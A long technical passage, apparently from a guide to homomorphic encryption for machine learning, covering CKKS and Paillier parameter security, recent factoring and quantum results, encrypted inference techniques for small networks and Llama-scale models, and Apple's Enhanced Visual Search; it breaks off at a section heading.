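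Security levels are in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack takes about as much work as searching for a 128-bit key. Bossuat and colleagues used the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that calculates the cost of known attacks, to find the largest q that each N allows. These are their limits, in bits, for keys whose coefficients are random choices of −1, 0 and 1:

| N | CKKS slots | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
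|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 | 2048 | 106 | 73 | 56 |
| 8192 | 4096 | 214 | 147 | 114 |
| 16,384 | 8192 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 1747 | 1199 | 929 |

Doubling N roughly doubles the room for multiplications, but it more than doubles the time each operation takes.

Many tutorials give slightly higher limits, 218 bits for N = 8192 and 438 for N = 16,384. These come from a 2018 community standard, whose tables two widely used libraries, OpenFHE 1.2.0 and SEAL 4.1.1, still followed when Bossuat and colleagues reviewed them. Attacks have improved since 2018, but using the old limits loses only about two bits of security, because at a given N the security level falls roughly in proportion as the bit length of q grows.

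Sparse keys are a bigger concern. Many bootstrapping implementations use keys in which nearly all coefficients are zero, because bootstrapping then uses fewer levels. Some attacks exploit the zeros, and Bossuat and colleagues left sparse keys out of their tables because the Lattice Estimator does not cover all of these attacks. A designer who uses sparse keys needs a separate security estimate.

Libraries differ in how much of this they handle. OpenFHE takes the depth and the security level, usually 128 bits by default, and works out the other parameters. SEAL supplies a list of upper limits. Lattigo, from Tune Insight, checked only that the chosen values would make the scheme work, so a program that decrypts correctly may still be insecure.

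### A worked example in CKKS

A small network with three layers of known weights and a squaring step after each of the first two has a depth of five, because each layer and each squaring uses one level. A 40-bit scale gives plenty of precision. In a similar CKKS setting from Bossuat and colleagues, with a 38-bit scale and seven levels, results were accurate to about 22 bits, or one part in five million.

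In practice, q is a product of primes, and each rescaling divides by one of them. The designer needs:

- one 60-bit prime that stays to the end and holds the result, with 20 bits to spare above the 40-bit scale for the whole-number part;
- five 40-bit primes, one for each multiplication;
- one 60-bit prime for key switching, the conversion back to the original key after a rotation or a multiplication of two ciphertexts. The server multiplies by this prime before the conversion and divides by it afterwards, which shrinks the noise that the conversion adds.

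The total is 60 + 5 · 40 + 60 = 320 bits. The ciphertexts use only the first 260, but the evaluation keys use all 320. Since the server holds those keys and could attack them, the security limit applies to the full 320 bits. N = 8,192 allows only 214 bits, so the designer needs at least N = 16,384, which allows 430. At 192-bit security, N = 16,384 allows only 297 bits, and the designer would need N = 32,768.

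A fresh ciphertext has two polynomials of 16,384 coefficients with 260 bits each, which comes to 1.06 MB. If all 8192 slots are full, each value takes 130 bytes, against 4 bytes in plaintext. A client with a single record of 82 numbers sends the same 1.06 MB for 328 bytes of data, over 3,000 times as much. A client that encrypts with its secret key can halve the upload, because one of the two polynomials is random and can be replaced by a short seed. The reply takes 246 kB, because only the 60-bit prime is left after five rescalings.

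The evaluation keys take far more space. For key switching, the server cuts the ciphertext into pieces, and each key is as large as one full-modulus ciphertext per piece. With six pieces, one for each prime, a key takes 7.9 MB. Summing all 8192 slots needs 13 rotation keys and squaring needs one more, so the server stores about 110 MB for each client. Using three pieces, and 120 bits instead of 60 for key switching, reduces each key to 4.7 MB and the total to 65 MB, and speeds up rotations. It also raises the modulus to 380 bits, which N = 16,384 still allows.

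Reducing the ring dimension to N = 8192 would more than halve the running time, but with the same prime sizes there is room for only two multiplications (60 + 2 · 40 + 60 = 200 bits). A 25-bit scale and 40-bit end primes would fit all five multiplications into 205 bits. However, noise and rounding took up about 16 bits of the 38-bit scale in Bossuat and colleagues' example, so a 25-bit scale might leave only nine bits, or errors of around 0.002. Some classifiers would tolerate this, so the smaller ring is worth trying on test data.

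Deeper networks need bootstrapping. Bossuat and colleagues list two CKKS settings with bootstrapping, both at N = 65,536 and close to the limit of 1747 bits. Bootstrapping uses 19 levels in each, which leaves ten levels for the actual calculation in one setting and six in the other.

### What factoring records mean for Paillier keys

Paillier's security depends on its modulus n being hard to factor. Because n is the same kind of number as an RSA modulus, RSA factoring records apply to it directly. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that a 1024-bit modulus gives about 80 bits of security, a 2048-bit modulus 112, and a 3072-bit modulus 128. Encryption time grows with roughly the cube of the key length, so encrypting with a 3072-bit key can take up to 27 times as long as with a 1024-bit key. This makes short keys tempting when a model update has millions of values.

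The largest publicly factored RSA modulus has 896 bits, according to *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) dates that record to 19 September 2026. Sixteen days earlier, a team at the AI company Cognition had factored a 260-digit number in three weeks, from first prompt to factors, using about $400,000 of GPU time. In both cases, AI did the engineering, using an existing algorithm, the number field sieve. The same paper estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key would cost about $30 million, and that 2048-bit keys are still about 10^11 times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

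In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a way to break many 1024-bit keys with fewer resources per key. The number field sieve searches for pairs of numbers that both split into small primes. One number in each pair need not depend on the key, so an attacker with many keys of the same length can find good candidates for that number once and reuse them. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown that this lowers the resources needed per key from L^1.976 to L^1.704, where L grows with the key length, though these formulas ignore factors that matter at real sizes.

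DeepMind's AI agents, under human supervision, found a better version, which the paper *Fan Factories* describes. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that it reduces the work of breaking each further 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after a preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. The Dutch news article *DeepMind* (WATTBA, 2026) specifies that the comparison is with earlier bulk methods. Nobody has implemented the algorithm, and the factor of 30 comes from a mathematical model. DeepMind's other result that month concerned forged signatures, which have no counterpart in Paillier. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) also reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

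Suppose the saving is 30 times compared with factoring a key alone. Then an attacker would pay around $30 million for the preparation and $1 million for each key after it. This changes the position of federated systems with 1024-bit Paillier keys in several ways:

- A small medical study might never have justified a $30 million attack. It could justify $1 million as an addition to an attack on other people's keys, including RSA keys of the same length.
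- Changing the key every round gives less protection, because each new key adds only the smaller cost.
- Splitting the secret key among the clients doesn't help at all, since factoring n yields the whole key.
- Moving to a longer key protects only future rounds. An attacker who recorded old ciphertexts can still decrypt them later.

New systems should use at least 3072 bits, and old ones should treat updates sent under 1024-bit keys as readable by a well-funded attacker.

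Later that month, rumours spread that an AI lab had found a much faster factoring method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had major results relevant to codebreaking (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). He added on 27 November that the one he knew about posed no imminent danger to any deployed system (America 2.0, *Has RSA encryption been broken?*, 2026). On 2 December, US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, 2026). Without a named algorithm, these reports don't favour any particular scheme, but they are a reason to build systems whose scheme and parameters are easy to change.

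### Quantum computers and lattice attacks

Shor's algorithm, from 1994, factors large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. Nobody has built one large enough, but the estimated requirements keep falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate for a 2048-bit key at a billion physical qubits and the 2019 estimate at 20 million. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) reduces the calculation to under a billion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic steps, on about 2,430 logical qubits. Logical qubits are error-corrected and each is made of many physical ones, so this count isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates. A longer Paillier key would delay such a machine only a little, because the running time of Shor's algorithm grows slowly with key length.

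An earlier draft by Bossuat and colleagues included separate limits for quantum attacks on learning with errors, the problem behind the lattice schemes. They removed those limits because quantum computers seem to speed up the best lattice attacks only mildly. No one has proved that the problem is hard. Confidence in its hardness comes from decades of failed attacks, and it has received more attention since NIST based its 2024 key-exchange standard, FIPS 203, on a closely related problem. But that standard uses a 12-bit modulus, while encrypted machine learning uses hundreds of bits or more, so the scrutiny doesn't fully apply.

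On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, that halves the effective key size of the lattice signature scheme HAWK. HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another, a different problem from learning with errors, so the attack is no reason to change HE parameters. The limits in the table come from the Lattice Estimator as it stood in August 2024. Bossuat and colleagues published their scripts, and a designer should rerun them with the current version of the estimator before fixing parameters for data that must stay secret for a long time.

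### Standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 18033-6 has covered Paillier since 2019. HomomorphicEncryption.org, a group from industry and academia, wrote the 2018 tables for the lattice schemes. Bossuat and colleagues prepared their guidelines to support a formal ISO/IEC standard, which they expected to cover BFV, BGV, CKKS, TFHE and FHEW, a close relative of TFHE. Anyone who wants to cite that standard in a contract should check which parts ISO has published.

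NIST has not standardised any FHE scheme, so a hospital can't ask a vendor for NIST-approved FHE. NIST's call for threshold schemes, in which several parties share a key, accepts FHE proposals, but its aim is to collect reference material, not to pick a winner. The hospital can ask the vendor for the ring degree, the full modulus including the key-switching primes, the way the software generates keys and noise, and the estimator's output for those values, and have a cryptographer check them against the current limits.

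## Run a small model on encrypted inputs

After the designer chooses the parameters, the client and server complete a setup once and then a short exchange for every input. The card-fraud detector from the HEIR demos is a convenient example because all 82 of its input numbers fit in one ciphertext. It outputs two scores, one for a legitimate payment and one for fraud.

### One prediction, step by step

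| Step | What the client holds | What the server holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on settings | Scheme parameters, input format, list of rotation distances | The same, plus the readable weights |
| 2. Generate keys | Secret key, public key, evaluation keys | Nothing new |
| 3. Upload evaluation keys | All its keys | The evaluation keys, stored for later requests |
| 4. Encode | The 82 numbers, as one polynomial | Nothing new |
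| 5. Encrypt and send | The input and its ciphertext | The ciphertext |
| 6. Evaluate | Nothing new | Encrypted results of each layer |
| 7. Return | Encrypted scores | Encrypted scores |
| 8. Decrypt | Two readable scores | Still only ciphertexts |

If the provider rescaled every feature before training the model, the client has to rescale its 82 numbers in the same way before encrypting them, so it needs the provider's scaling constants. It also needs the rotation distances so that it can generate the rotation keys, because the server can't make a missing key itself.

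In Kun's run on a single processor thread, setting up the encryption library took 2.2 seconds and preparing the model's weights took 0.6 seconds. After that, encrypting a payment took 19 milliseconds, running the model on it took 2 seconds, and decrypting the result took half a millisecond. The scores were 16.5 and −16.8, so the model classified the payment as legitimate.

Step 3 accounts for almost all the traffic. *FHE Benchmarks ML Inference*, the code for a public benchmark, includes a log of one prediction on an encrypted image of a handwritten digit. The encrypted image was 355 kB, the result 66 kB and the keys 1.4 GB. The prediction took 18 seconds. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, uploading the image takes a fraction of a second and uploading the keys takes more than nine minutes.

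### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

Most of the fraud detector's two seconds go into matrix multiplication, and the first layer alone takes 1.2 seconds. The number of rotations a layer needs depends on how the server arranges the matrix. *Algorithms in HElib*, Halevi and Shoup's report on an early homomorphic encryption library, describes an efficient arrangement that reads the matrix along its diagonals.

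Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, illustrate the method with the numbers 1 to 16 in a 4×4 matrix and the vector (1, 2, 3, 4). The rows of the matrix are (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16). The second diagonal starts at the 2 in the top row, runs down through 7 and 12, and wraps round to 13. The server multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the encrypted vector:

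| Readable diagonal | Encrypted vector, rotated | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6, 11, 16) | by 0: (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 12, 33, 64) |
| (2, 7, 12, 13) | by 1: (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 21, 48, 13) |
| (3, 8, 9, 14) | by 2: (3, 4, 1, 2) | (9, 32, 9, 28) |
| (4, 5, 10, 15) | by 3: (4, 1, 2, 3) | (16, 5, 20, 45) |

Adding the four products gives (30, 70, 110, 150), which is the right answer. The server used four multiplications, three rotations and one level.

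The obvious alternative is to multiply the encrypted vector by each row separately. Each row then needs two rotations to add up its four products, and a second multiplication to keep the total in one slot and set the others to zero. The four rows together take eight multiplications, eight rotations and two levels. In a deep network, the extra level is the biggest drawback because it brings the next bootstrap closer.

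Large matrices need one more trick, because n diagonals require n − 1 rotations, each over a different distance and with its own key. The baby-step giant-step method rotates in two stages. In the 4×4 case the server computes the vector rotated by 1, and uses the two copies it now has for all four diagonals:

- The first two diagonals give (5, 33, 81, 77), as before.
- The server shifts the last two diagonals by two places in advance, which takes no encrypted work because they are readable. They become (9, 14, 3, 8) and (10, 15, 4, 5). Multiplied by the same two copies and added, they give (29, 73, 25, 37).
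- One rotation by 2 turns this into (25, 37, 29, 73), and adding (5, 33, 81, 77) gives (30, 70, 110, 150).

This took two rotations instead of three. For a 4096×4096 matrix, it takes 126 rotations instead of 4095. At 7.9 MB per key, as in the CKKS example with N = 16,384, the client would upload about 1 GB of rotation keys instead of 32 GB. Garimella and colleagues counted 272 rotations for one layer of the Llama 3 language model, compared with 24,579 for a row-based method.

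The last layer of the fraud detector turns 64 numbers into 2, so its matrix is not square. Padding it with zeros to 64×64 would waste most of the computation. Kun (2024) explains a variant whose diagonals also wrap from the bottom of the matrix to the top, so two of them cover the whole layer. The server needs one rotation to align them and five more to add up the partial sums.

### Turning an activation into a polynomial

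Between matrix layers, a network applies an activation function to each value. The fraud detector uses the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other networks use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. CKKS can compute neither, so the designer approximates the function with a polynomial over a chosen interval.

For the interval from −4 to 4, a cubic that agrees with the sigmoid at 0, ±2 and ±4 is

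p(x) = 0.5 + 0.2137x − 0.00582x³

Inside the interval it is never off by more than about 0.03. Outside, it soon has nothing to do with the sigmoid:

| x | Sigmoid | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.770 |
| 20 | 1.000 | −41.8 |

An input of 8 should produce a value near 1 but produces a negative number. If the next activation applies the same polynomial to −41.8, the output is about 417. After a few more layers, the values no longer fit in the modulus and wrap around, so the client decrypts a meaningless result.

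A CKKS server can't cap large values at 4 as an ordinary program would, so the designer has to know the range before the first encrypted input arrives. Designers usually run the unencrypted model on validation data, record the largest value that reaches each activation, and add a margin. This method may be less reliable for fraud detection, because the payments that matter most may be unlike anything in the validation data.

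A wide margin makes the approximation less accurate. Fitting a cubic in the same way from −8 to 8 raises the worst error from 0.03 to about 0.11, and recovering the accuracy requires a higher-degree polynomial. ReLU is harder to approximate than the sigmoid because it has a sharp corner at zero. Some designers instead train the network with the polynomial already in place, so that the weights adapt to it.

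### Counting the depth

A polynomial of degree d needs at least log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. The cubic above needs two. The server computes x² and 0.00582x at the first level and multiplies them at the second. Narasimhan's encrypted logistic regression uses a degree-16 sigmoid, which needs five levels.

The small network in the CKKS parameter example, with three matrix layers and two squarings, used five levels. The fraud detector also has three matrix layers and two activations, but its activations are sigmoids, which need more levels than squarings. Each sigmoid takes two levels with the cubic and five with a degree-16 polynomial, so the detector would use 3 + 2 · 2 = 7 levels or 3 + 2 · 5 = 13.

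Each layer that sets unused slots to zero needs another level. HEIR's settings for the fraud detector allow 15 levels, so it runs without bootstrapping. Image classifiers soon need more levels than that. ResNet-20, a small classifier with 20 layers, needs repeated bootstrapping. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping took 82% of the 368 seconds that one 2023-era implementation needed per image.

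### Common faults

Encrypted programs often fail without an error message, because a wrong ciphertext decrypts just as smoothly as a right one. The pattern of wrong answers usually points to the cause:

| What the tester sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The program stops at a rotation | The client never generated a key for that distance |
| Huge, random-looking numbers for every input | The calculation ran out of levels, or the client used the wrong secret key |
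| Absurd scores for a few inputs, good ones for the rest | A value left the range of an activation polynomial |
| First output right, later ones wrong: (30, 65, 81, 64) in the 4×4 example | The client put the vector in the slots once. Rotation brought in zeros where the values should have wrapped round, so the client must repeat the vector |
| Plausible but wrong outputs: (26, 66, 106, 146) | The server rotated in the wrong direction, and libraries differ on which direction is positive |
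| Good precision, poor accuracy | The client rescaled its features differently from the provider |
| Only close decisions flip | Too little precision, from a small scale or a coarse polynomial |
| The server runs out of memory | Keys and encoded weights |

It helps to test in two stages. The first runs the model with its polynomials on unencrypted validation data, which shows how much accuracy the approximation loses. The second encrypts a sample and compares it with the unencrypted run layer by layer. HEIR can insert code that decrypts the intermediate values for this comparison, which in the fraud demo shows a loss of about two bits of precision by the end. A build with this code needs the secret key on the machine that runs it, so it should only be used with test keys and test data.

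### From CryptoNets to current small models

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) classified encrypted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. The network used squaring as its activation function and processed 4096 images together, with a different image in each slot. A batch took about 250 seconds, even if the client had only one image. This suited a bank with many cheques to process, but not someone who wanted one answer quickly. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) cut the waiting time by more than a factor of ten.

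ResNet-20 has since become a common test. Li and colleagues report 16.9 seconds per image and 10.5 MB of traffic, against five to six minutes for earlier systems. Much of the gain comes from running less of the network under encryption. They take a public pretrained model, freeze its early layers, and retrain only the later ones. The client runs the frozen layers on unencrypted data, then encrypts the output for the server to finish. They also replaced ReLU with a rough polynomial that needs only two levels, and kept 95% to 99% of the original accuracy. This design suits a provider that has fine-tuned an open model, but not one whose early layers are secret.

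In August 2026, Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presented four models that HEIR had converted to run on encrypted inputs. The times are for one prediction on a single processor thread:

| Model | What it does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Three-layer network that classifies a payment | 2 seconds |
| Network anomalies | Group of small networks that flag unusual traffic without showing the provider the packets | 30 seconds |
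| Recommendation | Ranks content from a user's encrypted features | 5 minutes |
| Hotword detection | Ten-layer convolutional network that listens for a trigger word in audio | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector takes about half a millisecond without encryption, so encryption makes it 4,000 times slower. The single-threaded times overstate how slow the other models need to be. Kun reports that colleagues ran the recommendation model in about half a second on one GPU, 50 times the 10 milliseconds the unencrypted version takes on a CPU. The hotword model has known performance problems that he hadn't had time to fix, but it takes 20 minutes and would have to be far faster to be useful, because a trigger word needs a prompt response.

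Memory is the other limit. The three larger models need 60 to 90 GiB, and the largest key sets take about 40 GiB per user. Kun doesn't give ciphertext sizes, but we can estimate them from the fraud demo's settings. A 30-bit first prime and up to 15 levels of 24 bits give a modulus of up to 390 bits. With N = 16,384, a fresh ciphertext takes up to 1.6 MB to hold 82 numbers.

HEIR doesn't yet automate the whole conversion. The developer has to export the model to MLIR, a general format for compilers, and mark by hand which inputs are secret and what range of values reaches each activation. HEIR also doesn't support every operation in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Kun says that balancing precision against speed still takes expertise in HE.

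Orion, another compiler, takes a PyTorch model, estimates ranges from training data and decides where to bootstrap. By default, it uses the baby-step giant-step method for every linear layer. Concrete, a compiler from the company Zama, translates Python programs to TFHE. *DuetFHE* (2026) speeds up activations on GPUs. CKKS slots can hold complex numbers, so it puts one real value in the real part and another in the imaginary part, and one activation step processes both.

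### When encrypted inference is worth it

Kun is unusually frank about where all this is useful. He looks for applications that meet four conditions:

- A small model is good enough. Some teams at Google told him that large transformers had not helped in their field, and that their models had changed little since about 2020.
- Both sides have something to hide. If only the user's data were sensitive, the provider could ship the model to the user's device. HE makes sense when the provider also can't risk releasing the weights.
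- Few people use the service at once. Moving 40 GiB of keys onto a GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the prediction itself.
- The server doesn't need to know the result. A fingerprint check fails this test, since the server has to learn whether to open the door and can't rely on the client to report it honestly.

The third condition rules out most consumer services. A million users with 40 GiB of keys each would need about 43 petabytes, or more than 2,000 disks of 20 TB. At the $500 per disk that Kun assumes, they would cost over a million dollars. His figure of 512 disks is about four times too low for 40 GiB per user. Bootstrapping accounts for most of the key material, so a shallow model that avoids it could need as little as 1 GiB per user.

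The applications he suggests are mostly between businesses. A manufacturer could diagnose a factory's machines without learning what the factory makes, or two companies could compute joint statistics once a month, when a slow calculation would be acceptable. His network-anomaly demo fits less well than it seems to, because its model has to be trained on the customer's normal traffic. Either the customer sees the model or the training must also run under encryption.

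### Apple's photo search and caller lookup

The main consumer deployment, Enhanced Visual Search in Apple's Photos app, gets around the key problem by having the server do very little. It lets people search their pictures for landmarks. A neural network on the phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The phone rounds the numbers to 8 bits, encrypts them with BFV and sends them to Apple's server. The server compares them with its own list of landmark embeddings, which is too large for a phone, and returns encrypted similarity scores. The phone decrypts the scores and chooses the best match, using other data, such as location, that never leaves the device.

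BFV fits because the comparisons are dot products of small whole numbers. Apple chose parameters for 128-bit security, including against quantum computers.

Comparing every query with the whole list would take too long, so Apple divides the list into shards of similar landmarks. The phone works out which shard is closest and sends the shard's number in a form the server can read. That number gives something away, since a shard of similar landmarks narrows down what the photo shows. Apple adds two protections that have nothing to do with HE:

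- The phone sends fake queries along with real ones, and the server can't tell them apart. Apple states the resulting differential privacy guarantee as ε = 0.8 for each user's photo library, with a δ (a small allowance for failure) of one in a million. Setting δ aside, an observer who starts out 50% sure of some fact about the library can't get above about 69%.
- A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, so that Apple can't link queries to a person or to each other.

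Caller lookup needs an exact match, so Apple uses private information retrieval. In its simplest form, the client sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies each database entry by the encrypted number in its position and adds up the results. For the entries 17, 42 and 8 and the list (0, 1, 0), the total is 42, and the server never learns which entry it sent. Apple's version looks up entries by a keyword, here the phone number. Apple uses the same technique to check web addresses against a list of adult sites when parents have set restrictions.

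Most of the criticism of Enhanced Visual Search was about Apple switching it on by default. On 28 December 2024 the Mac developer Jeff Johnson discovered the setting and objected that his computer was sending data to Apple without his consent. Without disputing the cryptography, he argued that any software can have bugs, and that since he never wanted to search for landmarks, he was taking a risk for no benefit. His post reached the top of the forum Hacker News. According to Kun, who collects public reactions to HE, the cryptographer Matthew Green commented that he could have evaluated the system himself, but Apple had enabled it while he was on holiday. The writer Evan Boehs worked through the protocol, liked it and left the feature on, but concluded that "technical understanding is no substitute for consent". Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks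 Remotely* criticised Apple for neither announcing the feature nor saying plainly what it did.

Apple has responded to concerns about privacy but has said little about consent. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* explains that the decryption keys stay on the device, that Apple doesn't keep the requests, and how to turn the feature off. When two of its developers presented the system at the Real World Crypto conference in March 2025, they promised on one slide that queries stay private "even from Apple", but they didn't address the complaint about the default. Johnson's objection that Apple should have asked first would stand even if all of these privacy claims were true.

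## Run a language model on encrypted prompts

Apple's server only compares one encrypted list of numbers with a database. A language model passes every token of a prompt through dozens of layers, and under HE the server has to compute every layer without decrypting. Most recent systems run Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, open models from Meta with seven and eight billion weights. Both turn each token into 4096 numbers and pass them through 32 layers of the same design, called transformer layers.

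### What one layer computes

The first half of a layer, attention, lets each token use information from other tokens. The server multiplies each token's numbers by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first token should take from the second. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the values is the token's new content. Llama runs 32 of these computations, called "heads", in parallel. The second half, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. In Llama 3 it expands the token's 4096 numbers to 14,336, applies an activation function called SiLU, and reduces them to 4096 again.

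Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, timed one layer on 128 encrypted tokens. They used THOR, a packing layout designed for BERT, an older and much smaller language model:

| Step | Operation under CKKS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, twice | Inverse square root, as a polynomial | 0.1 |
| Queries, keys and values | Encrypted data times known weights | 5.4 |
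| Scores | Encrypted matrix times encrypted matrix | 4.8 |
| Softmax | Exponential and inverse square root, as polynomials | 4.8 |
| Weighted sum of values | Encrypted matrix times encrypted matrix | 2.0 |
| Output matrix | Encrypted data times known weights | 5.4 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | Encrypted data times known weights | 27.2 |
| SiLU | Polynomial | 0.4 |
| Bootstrapping, position encoding, layout changes | Various | 9.1 |

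Multiplying by the readable weights is fast, but encoding them as polynomials first takes most of the time. In a separate profile of the matrix products, this encoding took 28 of 44 seconds, while the rotations and multiplications took about four. The layout needs 425,984 encoded pieces of weight for each layer, because each piece fits only one position in the input. Even at 1 MB each, they would fill 426 GB per layer, so the server kept rebuilding them. Fan and colleagues' own layout, Themis, lets different tokens share the encoded weights. It cut the time for all 32 layers on one H100, a data-centre GPU, from 1,652 seconds to 366.

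Park and colleagues avoid slots for these products. They write the values directly into the polynomial's coefficients, which reduces multiplying by a weight matrix to a few ordinary matrix products that GPU libraries already do fast. But converting between slots and coefficients uses up levels.

### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

Both matrices used to compute the scores are encrypted, so the server can't prepare either in advance. A 2×2 case shows the usual method. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

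- The server shifts the second row of A by one place, which gives (1, 2) and (4, 3), and the second column of B by one place, which gives (5, 8) and (7, 6).
- It multiplies these slot by slot to get (5, 16) and (28, 18).
- It swaps the columns of the shifted A, giving (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the rows of the shifted B, giving (7, 6) and (5, 8). Their slot-by-slot product is (14, 6) and (15, 32).
- The sum of the two products is (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is A times B.

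This takes three levels, one for the opening shifts, one for moving the columns and one for the multiplication. With 128 tokens, each head multiplies 128×128 matrices in 128 such rounds, and the server packs many heads side by side so that one operation processes them all at once.

If A is unencrypted, the server can rearrange it beforehand without using any levels. Park and colleagues also remove the opening shift of B by leaving each result in the shifted arrangement that the next product needs, so each product needs only one level.

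### Softmax with additions and multiplications

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Approximating an exponential over a wide range takes a polynomial of very high degree, so the server shrinks the scores first. It can undo the shrinking afterwards because squaring the softmax weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 has the same effect as doubling all the scores.

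Take the scores 4, 2 and 0:

- Subtracting the largest score doesn't change the result and gives 0, −2 and −4.
- Dividing by four gives 0, −0.5 and −1, and the exponentials are 1, 0.607 and 0.368.
- Squaring them and dividing by the total of the squares, 1.503, gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.
- Squaring and dividing once more gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which is the softmax of the original scores.

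The server can't look up the largest score, so it subtracts a fixed upper bound measured on sample text. It also can't divide, so before each squaring it multiplies by the inverse square root of the total, which it computes with a polynomial.

Park and colleagues approximate the exponential with a degree-15 polynomial, which takes four levels, then do two rounds of squaring at two levels each. This brings their softmax to eight levels, down from 13 in the method they started from. The inverse square root needs a polynomial of degree 128, but it runs on very little data because each row of scores has only one total, so they use the empty slots to speed it up. Any polynomial of even degree with a positive leading coefficient equals the sum of two squares minus a constant. The server can therefore evaluate two polynomials of half the degree side by side, square them, add the results and subtract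 the constant. Repeating this split makes the number of slow operations grow with the logarithm of the degree instead of its square root.

### Why rare large values are costly

A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. Since the server can't see which ciphertext slots hold these values, it has to apply a polynomial that covers the whole range to every slot. At a fixed accuracy, the polynomial's degree grows roughly in proportion to the width of the range.

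Bootstrapping also becomes less precise, because its inputs must be between −1 and 1. The server has to divide the values by the largest one expected, bootstrap, and multiply back, which also multiplies the error. One of the feed-forward matrices produces values up to 311, and scaling for that range loses about eight bits of precision, when the whole calculation needs about twelve.

Many of the extreme values appear when the model processes certain tokens at the very start of a text. One remedy, taken from work on compressing language models, is for the server to put a few fixed tokens in front of every prompt. The server can process these tokens in advance without encryption because they contain no information about the user. Adding them lowers the largest normalisation input from 2,244 to under 8.

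Other large values sit in the same few of the 4096 positions for almost every token. The server spreads them out by rotating the whole vector, in the geometric sense. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4). With 4096 positions, a single value of 320 can become 5 in every position. The provider builds the rotation and its inverse into the neighbouring weight matrices before deployment, so the rotation adds no encrypted work. With both remedies, the 311 falls to 1.9, and bootstrapping loses one bit instead of eight.

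The ranges are still estimates from sample text. Fan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles with general web text and found that the typical ranges matched, although some positions in some layers differed. They widened every range by a factor of 1.2. A hospital should repeat the measurement on its own notes, because abbreviations and drug names could push a value out of range.

### Where the bootstraps fall

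A ciphertext with few levels left is small and fast to compute on, so designers put the largest matrix products just before a bootstrap. In Park and colleagues' system, each layer bootstraps after computing the queries, keys and values, and again after adding the position information. Inside softmax, only the row totals go through a bootstrap. For 128 encrypted tokens in a 4096-token context, the 32 heads produce 16.8 million scores, which fill 256 ciphertexts, while the 4,096 row totals fit in one. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bootstrap time of 33.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, refreshing all the scores once would take eight such cards about a second per layer, while Park and colleagues' whole attention step takes 1.5 seconds.

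Approximating an activation less accurately can help indirectly. When Fan and colleagues allowed SiLU a larger error, the degrees of its polynomials across all 32 layers summed to 998 instead of 2,048, and the next matrix product could then run on smaller ciphertexts. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) changed how the server computes softmax and normalisation, and reduced bootstrapping by up to 46%.

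Adding GPUs speeds up encrypted inference less than proportionally. With a compiler by You et al. that decides how to divide the work, one bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 and 11.5 on eight. For a full Llama prompt, eight GPUs were less than four times as fast as one, because softmax and normalisation contain chains of bootstraps that have to run one after another.

### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

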